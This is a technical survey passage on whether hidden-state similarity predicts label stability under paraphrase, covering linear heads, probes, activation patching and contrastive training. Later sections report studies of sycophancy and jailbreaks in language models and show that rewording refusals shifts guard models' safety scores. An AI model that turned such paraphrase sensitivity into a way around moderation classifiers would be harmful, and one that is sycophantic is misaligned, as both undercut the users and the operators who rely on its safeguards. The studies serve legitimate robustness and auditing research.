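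Standardising carries a similar risk. A dimension with a very large spread may reflect punctuation in a pretrained model, but in a fine-tuned classifier it may carry the label, and standardising would put it on the same scale as the other 767 dimensions. If the head is a single layer, the tester can multiply each dimension's standard deviation by its weight in the head to see how far that dimension typically moves the log odds. A dimension that dominates the cosine but has a product near zero is probably an artifact. If the product is large, the raw score contains information that standardising would hide.

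It is also uncertain how far overlap outweighs meaning after fine-tuning. Sentiment training directly rewards a network for separating "enjoyed" from "hated", which general-purpose training does not. The *PAWS* results show that suitable examples can teach BERT to respond to small changes in word order, but Zhang and colleagues measured its answers, not its hidden states.

Ralev and colleagues measured similarity after training four search encoders on near-identical sentences with different meanings. Similarity fell clearly for negation and reversed spatial relations, and less clearly for swapped roles. Search quality on other datasets dropped by 8% to 9% in three encoders and by 40% in the fourth. A classifier doesn't have to support general search, so it may avoid most of that loss, but these experiments did not test a classifier.

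## Whether hidden-state similarity predicts stable labels

After correcting similarity scores for the baseline and for word overlap, a tester still has to check whether the scores predict stable labels. Similarity would help find unstable texts if labels changed mostly on low-similarity paraphrases. For a classifier with a simple head, a short calculation shows how hidden states relate to labels.

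### What a linear head responds to

With two labels and a single-layer head, the score of a hidden state h is the log odds given earlier,

s = w · h + b,

with learned weights w and a constant b. The label is positive if s is above zero and negative if it is below. If a rewrite changes the hidden state to h′, the score changes by

s′ − s = w · (h′ − h).

Only movement along w matters, however far the hidden state travels at right angles to it.

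The boundary between the labels consists of the points where the score is zero, and h lies at a distance of |s| / ‖w‖ from it. The label therefore can't flip as long as

‖h′ − h‖ < |s| / ‖w‖.

A longer movement can flip the label, depending on its direction. The next table gives examples with w = (1, 0), b = 0 and an original at (0.1, 1), which is 0.1 from the boundary.

| Hidden state of the rewrite | Cosine with the original | Distance moved | Score (original: 0.1) | Label |
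|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Flips |
| (2, 1) | 0.53 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Stays |
| (0.1, −1) | −0.98 | 2.0 | 0.1 | Stays |

The label flips on the rewrite with the highest cosine similarity to the original. At (2, 1), the hidden state has moved far from the original but also away from the boundary, so the classifier is more confident in the same label. At (0.1, −1), the hidden state points in almost the opposite direction from the original, but the score is unchanged.

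Cosine similarity can also guarantee that the label stays the same if b is zero, because the label then depends only on the direction of h. In the example, h is 5.7 degrees from the boundary, so any rewrite whose hidden state has a cosine above 0.995 with h keeps the label. The same guarantee holds if b has the same sign as w · h. If the signs are opposite, even a cosine of 1 does not guarantee the same label. With b = −1, the hidden states (2, 1) and (0.5, 0.25) point the same way, but their scores are 1 and −0.5.

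When hidden states have many dimensions, most directions have little effect on the label. A movement of length r in a random direction typically has a component of r/√d along w, where d is the number of dimensions. For BERT's 768 dimensions, that is about r/28. If paraphrases moved hidden states at random, similarity would mostly measure movement that has little effect on the head's output. Paraphrases don't move them at random, so a tester has to measure how much of the movement lies along w.

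With more than two labels, each label has its own weights and constant. Comparing the predicted label t with another label i uses wₜ − wᵢ in place of w and bₜ − bᵢ in place of b. The prediction stays the same as long as the score against every other label is positive. For a prompted language model, the weights are the output layer's weights for the label words, and h is the last token's vector after the final normalisation.

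### Layers further from the head

These formulas apply to the vector that the head receives. If a tester compares an earlier layer, the remaining layers come between the hidden state and the score. The closest equivalent of w is then the gradient ∇s(h), which gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in h:

s′ − s ≈ ∇s(h) · (h′ − h).

This approximation is accurate only for small movements, and a full rewording usually causes a larger one. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance, the label is guaranteed not to change while ‖h′ − h‖ < |s| / L, but provable values of L for deep networks are usually too large for this guarantee to be useful.

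Pooling causes another problem, because the later layers use every token's vector rather than the average. "Not bad but good" and "not good but bad" have the same average word embedding but should get different labels. Conversely, a paraphrase that shares no words with the original starts from different embeddings, even in a model whose later layers remove the difference completely. Similarity in an early layer is therefore weak evidence about the label, which is another reason to include the final layer in any comparison.

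### The same hidden states with different heads

If similarity determined how easily labels change, two classifiers with identical hidden states would behave alike. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues tested this in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) by freezing an encoder and training several linear heads on its vectors. The heads differed only in their random starting weights.

They measured "counterfactual success", the share of texts whose label changes when a search alters the text's vector without rewriting the text. The search moves the vector step by step in the direction that raises the score of the runner-up label, staying within a fixed distance of the starting point. It stops when the label changes or after a fixed number of steps. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest values among the heads trained on IMDb reviews.

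| Encoder | Range in accuracy | Range in counterfactual success |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| DistilBERT | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With BERT, classifier heads of equal accuracy differed by 33 percentage points in the share of labels the search could change. The similarity between any two reviews was the same for every head, so no similarity score could have predicted which heads' labels were easier to change.

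Gemou and colleagues attribute the differences to the position of each head's boundary. When they varied the training penalty on large weights, heads whose boundaries were farther from the texts on average had lower counterfactual success, while accuracy hardly changed. Some of this may come from the search itself, because with a linear head the basic search takes steps in proportion to the head's weights, so a head with small weights could run out of steps before reaching a nearby boundary. Switching to other optimisers, some of which adjust the step length, changed the ranking of encoders little, but changing the step size or the distance limit affected it more.

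The search can also end at a vector that no text would produce, like the points in the ε-ball described earlier. The experiment therefore shows how close labels are to changing, but a tester still needs real paraphrases to measure how often they change. A low success rate means the boundary is hard to reach, which protects the label against paraphrases but may also keep it from changing when a counterfactual rewrite should change it.

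### Close in one model, far apart in another

Testers often keep only paraphrases that a separate embedding model places close to the original. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) works out how far such paraphrases could move a classifier's hidden state in the worst case.

They treat a small change in wording as a continuous change u, so that calculus applies. It moves the reference embedding by J_P u and the classifier's hidden state by J_M u, where J_P and J_M are matrices of rates of change. The largest ratio between the two squared movements is

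λ\* = max over u of ‖J_M u‖² / ‖J_P u‖².

If a paraphrase may move the reference embedding by at most η, it can move the hidden state by at most η√λ\*. For the label, only the part along w counts. With w scaled to length 1, the corresponding ratio is

Σ = max over u of (w · J_M u)² / ‖J_P u‖²,

and the largest movement along w is η√Σ. If γ is the distance from the hidden state to the boundary, some change in wording can flip the label exactly when

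η√Σ > γ.

The smallest movement in the reference model that can flip the label is therefore γ/√Σ. A text is fragile if it lies near the boundary or if small changes in wording can move it far along w. These conditions are exact for the linear approximation but not for the network.

Σ cannot exceed λ\*, and a large gap between them means that the worst-case movement is mostly irrelevant to the label. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measured the gap for FinBERT, a BERT classifier for the sentiment of financial texts, on about 190 sentences that it labelled correctly. The median ratio of λ\* to Σ was about 112 when they modelled changes in wording as blends of tokens and about 30 when they used real paraphrases. Since these are squared distances, the hidden state could typically move about 11 times as far in its most sensitive direction as along w with blended tokens, and about 5 times as far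 with real paraphrases.

The calculation greatly overestimates how often real paraphrases flip labels. At the largest distances considered, it implied that the labels of 97% of the sentences could flip. But only 39% of the sentences had at least one generated paraphrase that crossed the boundary, typically out of 35. With four paraphrases per sentence, the figure was 11%.

One reason is that a few dozen paraphrases cover only a few of the possible directions. Another is that real paraphrases lie outside the range where the approximation was found to hold. In a test with token blends, it held in the reference model only up to a distance of about 0.03, while even the closest real paraphrases were about 0.25 away (a cosine of 0.97). The theory's upper limits on the share of flippable sentences reached 100% at a distance of about 0.2, so they placed no restriction on how many sentences real paraphrases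 could flip.

The paraphrases came from an attack method, so the 39% is not a normal flip rate. They were filtered by similarity in the reference model, which can stay high even when a paraphrase reverses the meaning, so some of the flips may have been correct.

### Stable answers over shifting hidden states

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which the answer stays the same but the hidden state changes. The researchers tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, and they altered the images instead of the text. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. The cosine compares the hidden states of the last token before the answer. The last column uses a different vector, averaged over an answer in the model's own words, and shows how far that vector moved as a fraction of the average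 distance between unrelated images.

| Change to the image | Answers that flipped | Cosine with the original | Movement relative to unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 0.995 | 4% |
| Padded or cropped | 6.5% | 0.995 | 5% |
| Shrunk and resized | 7.9% | 0.993 | 5% |
| Shrunk and padded | 8.0% | 0.992 | 6% |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 0.976 | 9% |
| Text such as "Answer is B" written on it | 19.2% | 0.918 | 78% |

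Wani and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the vectors moved almost as far as those of unrelated images although four in five answers stayed the same. The averages include the pairs whose answers flipped, but the stable pairs probably moved a long way too. Even if the flipped pairs had moved exactly as far as unrelated images, the stable pairs would have averaged 72% of that distance. Some of that movement may reflect different wording in the model's free answers.

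This shift in the hidden state is also probably not a fault. The text on the image always named an option the model had not chosen. A model that encodes the text but rightly doesn't use it to answer should have a different hidden state and the same answer.

Across the table, the changes that moved the hidden state further also flipped more answers, which supports using similarity as a warning. The order was roughly the same in Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family. However, similarity did not show which model was more stable in this study. Gemma's cosines were at least as high as Qwen's for all six changes, but it flipped more answers on five of them.

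Averages over kinds of edit are also a poor guide to individual texts. Arakelyan and colleagues found that, for the inference models described earlier, embedding distances had almost the same distribution whether or not the label changed.

### What probes find in reworded text

Some researchers look for specific information in the hidden states instead of measuring overall similarity. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input, and test how well it works after the text is reworded.

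In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ten open language models to separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translation into French or Spanish. They trained a new probe for each altered version, so a worse result means the information separating true from false had become harder to find, not just that a probe trained on the original statements no longer worked.

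The probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. They generally did worse when the altered text was less likely under the model. Translation reduced their performance even though the translated text was no less likely under the model. Negating the statements did not reduce performance.

On exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, the probes' performance fell at least as steeply as on the full set. This doesn't show that the model kept answering correctly while its hidden states deteriorated, because those correct answers were to the original wording. Haller and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each simple statement was true, and its answers deteriorated faster than the probes' performance, so an ordinary test of the outputs would also have revealed the problem. They did not test ordinary paraphrases,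 which they considered too hard to generate reliably.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much sharper drop. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, then trained a linear probe to tell the two versions' hidden states apart. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59, close to chance, on paraphrased ones. Word swaps, sentence restructuring and back-translation all had about the same effect. Unlike the probes for true statements, this one kept the weights it had learned on the original questions, as the head of a deployed classifier would.

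Zolfaghari concludes that the probe had learned the surface wording of the questions. But in the same study, the probe scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on questions from a completely different exam, where a probe that depended on exact wording should have failed too. An unnoticed difference in how the paraphrase test was run seems at least as likely an explanation. The probe may also have detected traces of the fine-tuning runs, since a similar probe could almost perfectly separate two control models trained on unrelated data. Zolfaghari doesn't report whether the models' own answers changed on the paraphrases, so the study is weak evidence about stable labels.

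In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied answers and hidden states together. They trained a language model to paraphrase factual questions so that the meaning stays the same but another model gets the answer wrong. A single such paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B fail about 40% of the time on questions it had answered correctly. The harmful and harmless paraphrases had similar lengths and grammatical complexity.

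They then embedded each question together with the model's answer and measured the distance between the original and paraphrased versions. The distances were larger when the paraphrase had caused an error. This is partly circular, because the embeddings include the answers, and a wrong answer differs from the right one. The measure also can't warn of an error in advance, since it requires the model's answer.

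A layer-by-layer analysis by Yu and colleagues is more informative because it measures movement along the direction that determines which answer the model favours. At each layer, they calculated how much the model favoured the first token of the correct answer over that of the wrong one. In the example they show, the later layers increasingly favoured the correct answer for the original question and the wrong answer for the paraphrase, but a single example can't show how common this pattern is.

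### Early warning or irrelevant movement

Similarity can reasonably serve as an early warning, because a test with a few paraphrases can miss a text whose hidden state has moved most of the way to the boundary. A small enough movement guarantees a stable label, and in the image study, ranking the kinds of change by average movement gave the right order. Similarity also doesn't depend on a particular head. If a developer plans to retrain the head or use one encoder for several tasks, movement that doesn't affect the current head's output may matter later.

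The argument against using hidden-state similarity to predict stable labels is that a network can usefully represent features that don't affect the label. A sentiment classifier may represent a formal review and a chatty one differently without that difference affecting its head's output. Penalising the difference would confuse sensitivity to wording with instability. FinBERT's most sensitive directions were mostly poorly aligned with the direction that determines its label, and the heads trained on frozen vectors behaved differently although all their similarities were identical.

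The case against using hidden-state similarity to predict whether a particular classifier will keep its label is stronger than the case for it. The classifier's score already measures the change that affects the label, and anyone who can read the hidden states can also compute the score. Similarity is more useful for comparing kinds of edit within one model or for checking an encoder before it has a classification head. Low similarity is a reason to look at a text more closely, but it doesn't show that the classifier is unstable.

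### Measures tied to the head

The simplest head-aware measure is the change in score, s′ − s. Dividing it by ‖w‖ gives the distance moved along w, in the same units as the hidden states. The tester can then calculate the share of the movement that affects the label:

|w · (h′ − h)| / (‖w‖ ‖h′ − h‖).

This is 1 if the hidden state moves along w and 0 if it moves at right angles to w. In the table of invented examples, it is 1 for the first two rewrites and 0 for the third.

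To see whether a movement is large enough to matter, compare it with the distance to the boundary:

q = (s − s′) / s.

The label flips when q is greater than 1. In the same table, q is 2 for the rewrite that flips the label, −19 for the one that moves away from the boundary and 0 for the one that leaves the score unchanged. If the classifier labels the original correctly, q should be below 1 for a paraphrase, ideally close to 0, and above 1 for a counterfactual rewrite. Unlike pair accuracy, q measures how narrowly a classifier passed or failed. Because q becomes unstable when s is close to zero, it is best to report the change in score as well.

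For a head with several layers, a tester can compute the scores and use the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary. Gemou and colleagues estimate it as the gap between the top two scores divided by the length of the gap's gradient. For earlier layers, the tester can apply the final head to the intermediate hidden states, as in the layer-by-layer analysis above, or train a separate probe at each layer. The final head may not work well on early layers, and a probe may pick up information that the classifier doesn't use.

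The change in score for a given paraphrase can't count as a prediction of its label, because the original score plus the change determines the label exactly. A fair test uses some paraphrases to predict what will happen on others:

1. Write about ten checked paraphrases of each text and divide them at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, measure the average similarity to the original and the typical size of the change in score, σ.
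3. On the second half, record which labels flip.
4. Compare how well three quantities predict those flips: the average similarity, the original's score |s|, and the ratio |s|/σ.

The ratio resembles the worst-case quantity γ/√Σ but uses typical changes. Suppose two texts have scores of 2.0 and 0.6, and the typical change for both is σ = 0.5. The first text is 4σ from the boundary, so its label should almost never flip. The second is 1.2σ away, so if the changes follow a normal distribution around zero, the label will flip for about 12% of its paraphrases. With five paraphrases per text, σ is only a rough estimate, and averaging it over similar texts may give better results.

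If adding similarity to |s| doesn't improve prediction of the flips, similarity isn't a useful early warning for that classifier.

### Swapping hidden states between texts

All these measurements are correlations, except at the head's input, where the formula for the score is exact. To test whether a difference at an earlier layer causes a label to change, a tester can use activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one text into the processing of another.

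Suppose the classifier labels an original correctly and its paraphrase wrongly. The test works as follows:

1. Run the original and save the hidden state at one layer and one token position.
2. Run the paraphrase up to the same layer.
3. Replace its hidden state at that position with the saved one, then let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. See whether the label changes back, and record the change in score even if it doesn't.
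5. Repeat for other layers and other pairs.

The two texts usually have different numbers of tokens, so most positions don't correspond. The safest position to swap is one with the same role in both texts, such as BERT's [CLS] token or the last token of a prompt. Swapping the classification head's whole input always restores the original's label because the head has no other input, so only swaps at earlier layers are informative.

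Swapping hidden states needs a control, which is to swap in a hidden state from an unrelated text with the same label. Suppose swapping in the original's hidden state at layer 8 restores the label in 70 of 100 pairs. If the control restores it in 68, the swap has mostly transferred the label. If the control restores it in only 20, the position also carries information specific to the original that affects the answer.

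The same method can test whether low similarity matters when the label is stable. If a paraphrase's hidden state is far from the original's, but inserting it into the original's run barely changes the score, the classifier makes little use of that difference at that position. Inserting a counterfactual rewrite's hidden state into the original's run should change the label if the classifier's decision depends on the hidden state at that layer and position.

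It is also possible to swap only the part that lies along a chosen direction. If v is the direction found by a probe, the tester replaces the paraphrase's hidden state h′ with

h′ + [v · (h − h′) / ‖v‖²] v.

This sets its value along v to the original's and changes nothing else. If the label changes back, the classifier probably uses that direction or something closely tied to it. If it doesn't, the probe may have found information that the classifier doesn't use, or the classifier may have copies of that information at other positions.

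Swaps can produce combinations of hidden states that no real text would, and the later layers may respond to the mismatch rather than to the information. Adding large artificial vectors makes this more likely. For each model, Zolfaghari computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the version trained on correct answers from that of the version trained on wrong answers. Zolfaghari then added this direction to the hidden states of the first version to see whether it would give more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers rose and fell without a consistent pattern, and many of the inspected outputs had broken down into repeated words, so the experiment could not show whether the direction had any causal role.

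## Training classifiers on rewrites and on hidden-state similarity

Developers can use rewrites and similarity scores to train a classifier as well as test it. In the 2019 film-review experiments, adding counterfactual rewrites to the training data greatly raised accuracy on similar rewrites. Later methods also train the hidden states directly, making them more similar for some pairs of texts and less similar for others.

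### Why counterfactual rewrites can remove a spurious cue

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the effect with a small linear model. Let x₁ stand for a review's opinion words, x₂ for its genre words, y for its label (here a number) and z for a common cause of both kinds of words, such as the audience a film was made for. Then

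x₁ = bz + u₁, x₂ = cz + u₂, y = ax₁ + u₃,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are independent random noise. Genre is correlated with the label but has no effect on it. A least-squares fit gives opinion a weight of *a* and genre a weight of 0, so a classifier that measured opinion perfectly would ignore genre.

This changes if the classifier measures opinion with some error. Suppose that a, b, c and all the variances are 1, and the error has variance v. The weights become

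3/(3 + 2v) for opinion and v/(3 + 2v) for genre.

With v = 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2. The classifier now relies partly on genre because genre helps predict the opinion, which is measured with error. Text isn't literally measured with error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that the imperfect features a network learns from limited data have a similar effect.

When the training data includes counterfactual rewrites, each genre word appears with both labels. The model's weight on genre then falls to zero, even if the measurement error remains. The same holds if causation runs the other way, from the writer's opinion to the words.

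If the model is right, damaging the opinion words in the training data should reduce accuracy most on unfamiliar kinds of text. To test this, the researchers replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. For a linear classifier, replacing every passage that human editors had changed cut accuracy by about 11 percentage points on IMDb and 29 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words cut it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31 points when the edited passages were replaced and by 14 when the other words were. The researchers call their analysis speculative, and real text is much more complicated than a two-variable model.

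### Training on a narrow set of edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, add a second feature that determines the label. Given the premise that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, an editor can turn "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors only change the verb, the number word appears equally often with both labels, as genre did. Training then lowers the number word's weight too, even though it helps determine the label.

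In this model, a classifier trained on such incomplete edits can do worse than one trained on no rewrites at all. Joshi and He put the break-even point, in a standardised case, where the edited features carry about 77% of the useful signal. (Solving the model directly from the stated assumptions gives 50%, so the exact figure is doubtful.)

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 inference pairs and 700 rewrites of one type, and tested it on rewrites of several types. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary pairs.

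| Training data | Word replacements | Insertions | Number words | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved scores on insertions but lowered them by 14 points on negations. The pattern was weaker on yes/no questions, where training on word replacements beat the baseline on all five types tested.

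With the number of examples fixed, using more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI pairs, which come from different sources than the training data. Adding more rewrites with the same mix of edit types helped less. Beyond about 2,000 examples, training on ordinary SNLI data gave better results on MNLI than training on the same amount of data with rewrites.

Rewrites can also strengthen a spurious cue. Workers often created contradictions by adding "not", so negation predicted contradiction better than in the original data. Training on rewrites gave 49.6% accuracy on pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, compared with 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues also found that rewrites could make inference models less robust to challenge examples.

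### Sentiment, sexism and hate speech

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained BERT either on originals alone or on an equally large mixture of originals and rewrites. Scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights each label equally. The last two columns show how far the score fell when synonyms replaced some of the words.

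| Task | Same source: originals | Same source: mixture | New source: originals | New source: mixture | Synonym fall: originals | Synonym fall: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The mixture lowered scores on texts from the same source and raised them on texts from a new source. Sen and colleagues conclude that it neither helped nor harmed robustness to word swaps, but the hate-speech classifier became noticeably less stable. Training on small edits that change the label evidently doesn't teach a classifier to ignore edits that preserve it.

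For sexism, edits to gender words, which act directly on what the label measures, worked better than general edits such as adding a negation. For hate speech, a mixture of both kinds worked best.

### PairCFR, step by step

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, try to stop a classifier from concentrating on the edited words. Their argument starts with one pair. The classification loss rewards a large difference between the scores of the original and the rewrite, and the unedited words contribute equally to both scores. Training can therefore reduce the loss most easily by raising the weights of the edited words. (The argument leaves out the other texts in the training data, which also affect those weights.)

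The method adds a second loss that compares each text with many others:

1. Put each original and its counterfactual rewrite in the same batch, the group of texts that the network processes before each update of its weights.
2. Take the final hidden state of each text, using the marker at the start, and compute the cosine similarity s between every two texts.
3. For each text i, compute the contrastive loss

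   L_CL = −average over p of log[exp(s_ip/τ) / (exp(s_ip/τ) + Σₙ exp(s_in/τ))],

   where p runs over the texts with the same label and n over those with a different label, including i's own rewrite. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest texts.
4. Compute the ordinary classification loss L_CE, which is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability.
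5. Update the network to reduce the combined loss

   L = λL_CL + (1 − λ)L_CE,

   where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

For BERT on film reviews, the best settings were λ = 0.7 and τ = 0.3. Suppose a review has a similarity of 0.8 to another positive review, 0.9 to its counterfactual rewrite and 0.2 to an unrelated negative review. With τ = 0.3, the contrastive loss is 0.93, and it pushes the rewrite away about ten times as hard as the unrelated review because the rewrite is much closer. Lowering the rewrite's similarity to 0.3 reduces the loss to 0.28.

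Qiu and colleagues trained classifiers on the 2019 study's human rewrites of IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs. The table gives average accuracy on datasets from other sources. For sentiment, these were Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and a second set of film reviews.

| Model and task | Ordinary data | Rewrites, classification loss only | Same, paired in batches | Both losses, not paired | PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
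| BERT, sentiment | 85.4% | 86.3% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 87.1% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| BERT, inference | 52.4% | 52.7% | 53.5% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| RoBERTa, inference | 64.7% | 63.8% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 66.8% |

PairCFR beat plain training on the same rewrites by 1 to 3 points. On SNLI itself, it scored about 3 points below a model trained on ordinary data. Larger batches improved results at first, then made no difference or slightly worsened them, perhaps because the many unrelated texts outweighed the rewrites.

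These scores are accuracies on individual items, so they don't show whether pair accuracy rose. PairCFR also uses no paraphrases. It pulls a review towards *every* review with the same label, which raises the similarity between an original and its paraphrase even if the network hasn't learned that they mean the same thing.

### Generated sets for language inference

In *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, Yang, Hwang and So (2024) generate the rewrites automatically. For each sentence pair, they make one new pair for each of the three labels, keeping the premise or the hypothesis fixed. They make some of these pairs by swapping nouns using WordNet and others with a language model. A contrastive loss pulls the original pair towards the new pair with the same label and away from the other two. They train on the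 classification loss afterwards, in a separate stage.

| Model and test | Original data | With generated pairs | With contrastive training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, human rewrites | 53.1% | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| RoBERTa, human rewrites | 59.8% | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| BERT, MNLI | 52.1% | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 58.5% | 69.7% | 70.5% |

Nearly all the gain came from the extra data. Contrastive training added less than a point in each row, and its effect was clearly larger than the variation between training runs only for RoBERTa on MNLI. Its contribution looks larger in PairCFR but is still modest.

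### Simulated paraphrases in vector space

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) introduces Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which simulates paraphrases by changing hidden states and so needs no rewritten texts. Fu and Barez started from 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each. For Llama-2-13b-chat, answer quality tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase was further from the original in layer 20 (rank correlation 0.36).

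Each training step has two loops. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and looks for the largest change δ to the hidden states that satisfies

|J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε,

where J is the model's loss on the reference answer. A penalty on violations, adjusted as the search proceeds, enforces the limit. The outer loop then keeps δ fixed and trains the model to produce the reference answer despite the change.

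The limit is meant to preserve meaning, but it only requires that the model can still predict the answer. If a classifier already ignores the difference between "enjoyed" and "hated", a change in that direction satisfies the limit, and the outer loop reinforces the mistake. Like the points in the ε-ball, δ may not correspond to any possible text.

Fu and Barez tested generated answers rather than labels, measuring how often a judge preferred them to GPT-4's. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on simulated paraphrases raised the average win rate from 15.4% to 15.5% for Llama-3-8b and from 12.6% to 14.1% for Mistral-7b. On the worst paraphrase of each request, the win rate rose from 1.4% to 2.0% for Llama and from 0.0% to 1.6% for Mistral. In these worst cases, training on generated paraphrases did slightly better than the new method for Mistral, and training for consistent answers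 did better for Llama. The results give little reason to prefer simulated paraphrases to real ones when training a classifier.

### When similarity is the training target

A large similarity margin is some evidence that an ordinary classifier has learned which edits matter. It is weaker evidence after contrastive training, which rewards the network for producing a large margin regardless of how it does so.

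Training can also lower the contrastive loss by using a dimension that the classification head ignores. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the head uses only the first, answering "positive" when it is above zero. Training has moved the original to (1, 5), its paraphrase to (−0.5, 5) and its counterfactual rewrite to (0.5, −5). The cosine with the original is 0.96 for the paraphrase and −0.96 for the rewrite, a margin of 1.91 out of a possible 2. Yet the classifier incorrectly labels the paraphrase negative and the rewrite positive. Training the head at the same time makes such an extreme case unlikely, but the contrastive loss does not rule it out.

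*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to the classification loss for the distance between two sets of pooled hidden states, one from original texts and one from texts altered by word-swapping attacks. Human checks of such attacks have found that many swaps damage the meaning. If some also reverse the correct label, the penalty trains the network to reduce a difference that it should preserve.

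Experiments on language models show that behaviour can become more consistent without hidden states becoming more similar. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to treat a prompt with a misleading addition, such as the user's wrong guess, like the same prompt without it. One method trained the outputs to match, and the other trained the hidden states to match. Both reduced agreement with wrong guesses about equally, but output training worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Output training increased the distance between the hidden states, while hidden-state training barely reduced the output loss. Measuring only hidden-state distance would therefore have missed the improvement from output training.

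Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found a case where training for hidden-state similarity made behaviour worse. When users repeatedly rejected its answers, Gemma-3-27B began to write replies that resembled distress. Training the outputs almost eliminated these replies, but three methods that matched internal states each made them more common than before training. However, the two new internal methods did better than output training at reducing agreement with users' wrong suggestions, so neither target is best for every behaviour.

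Consistency training can also preserve errors. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) concerns models that already behave badly. Similarly, if an original text has the wrong label, training a classifier to give its paraphrase the same label lowers the flip rate but adds a second error.

### What to hold out

A tester can restore some of the test's independence by keeping parts of it out of training. Those parts must also not be used to choose λ, τ or the final version of the model, because choosing by a score also fits the model to that score.

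- **Originals.** Keep each original and all its rewrites on one side of the split. Otherwise the classifier may meet a test review's paraphrase during training.
- **Rewriting method.** If one language model wrote the training rewrites, test on rewrites by people or by a different model.
- **Edit types.** Leave out one type, such as negation, train on the rest and test on the missing type. Repeat for each type, as a single average can hide a loss like the 14 points above.
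- **Layer and measure.** If training used the cosine of the final layer's start marker, also report another layer, averaged tokens and a rank-based measure. These are only partly independent, because changing one layer's output usually changes the others.
- **Label-based tests.** Measure the flip rate and pair accuracy on new triplets. No similarity score can replace these.

Two comparison models are also necessary, one trained on the same amount of ordinary data and the other on the same rewrites without the similarity loss. If the margin rises from 0.05 to 0.60 but the flip rate and pair accuracy match those of the second model, the similarity loss has changed the hidden states without making the labels more reliable.

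## Auditing a content-moderation classifier

Content-moderation classifiers label text as safe or unsafe. Some screen website comments, while others, called guard models or guardrails, screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. If rewording a comment changes its label, a platform may remove one comment and keep another with the same meaning.

### Consistency training for guard models

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models on chatbot answers and paraphrases of them. Each model gives an answer a safety score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "unsafe". One model gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations".

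Most of the paraphrases came from Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, which reworded texts from a hate-speech dataset. The same model judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a human similarity rating of at least 4 out of 5. Keeping only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but it then accepted just 7% of the equivalent pairs.

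Pinneri and Louizos also wrote two sets of paraphrases by hand, with 15 to 18 ways of refusing a request or agreeing with a user. A paraphrase can have a high average score and still score very low with a particular prompt. With Llama Guard 3 8B, the refusal "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average safety score of 0.976 across user prompts, but with one prompt it scored 0.99 lower than the standard refusal.

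They then trained the models to score paraphrases consistently, without human labels:

1. Score all the paraphrases of one answer, giving p₁ to pₙ.
2. Choose one target score p̂ for the whole set.
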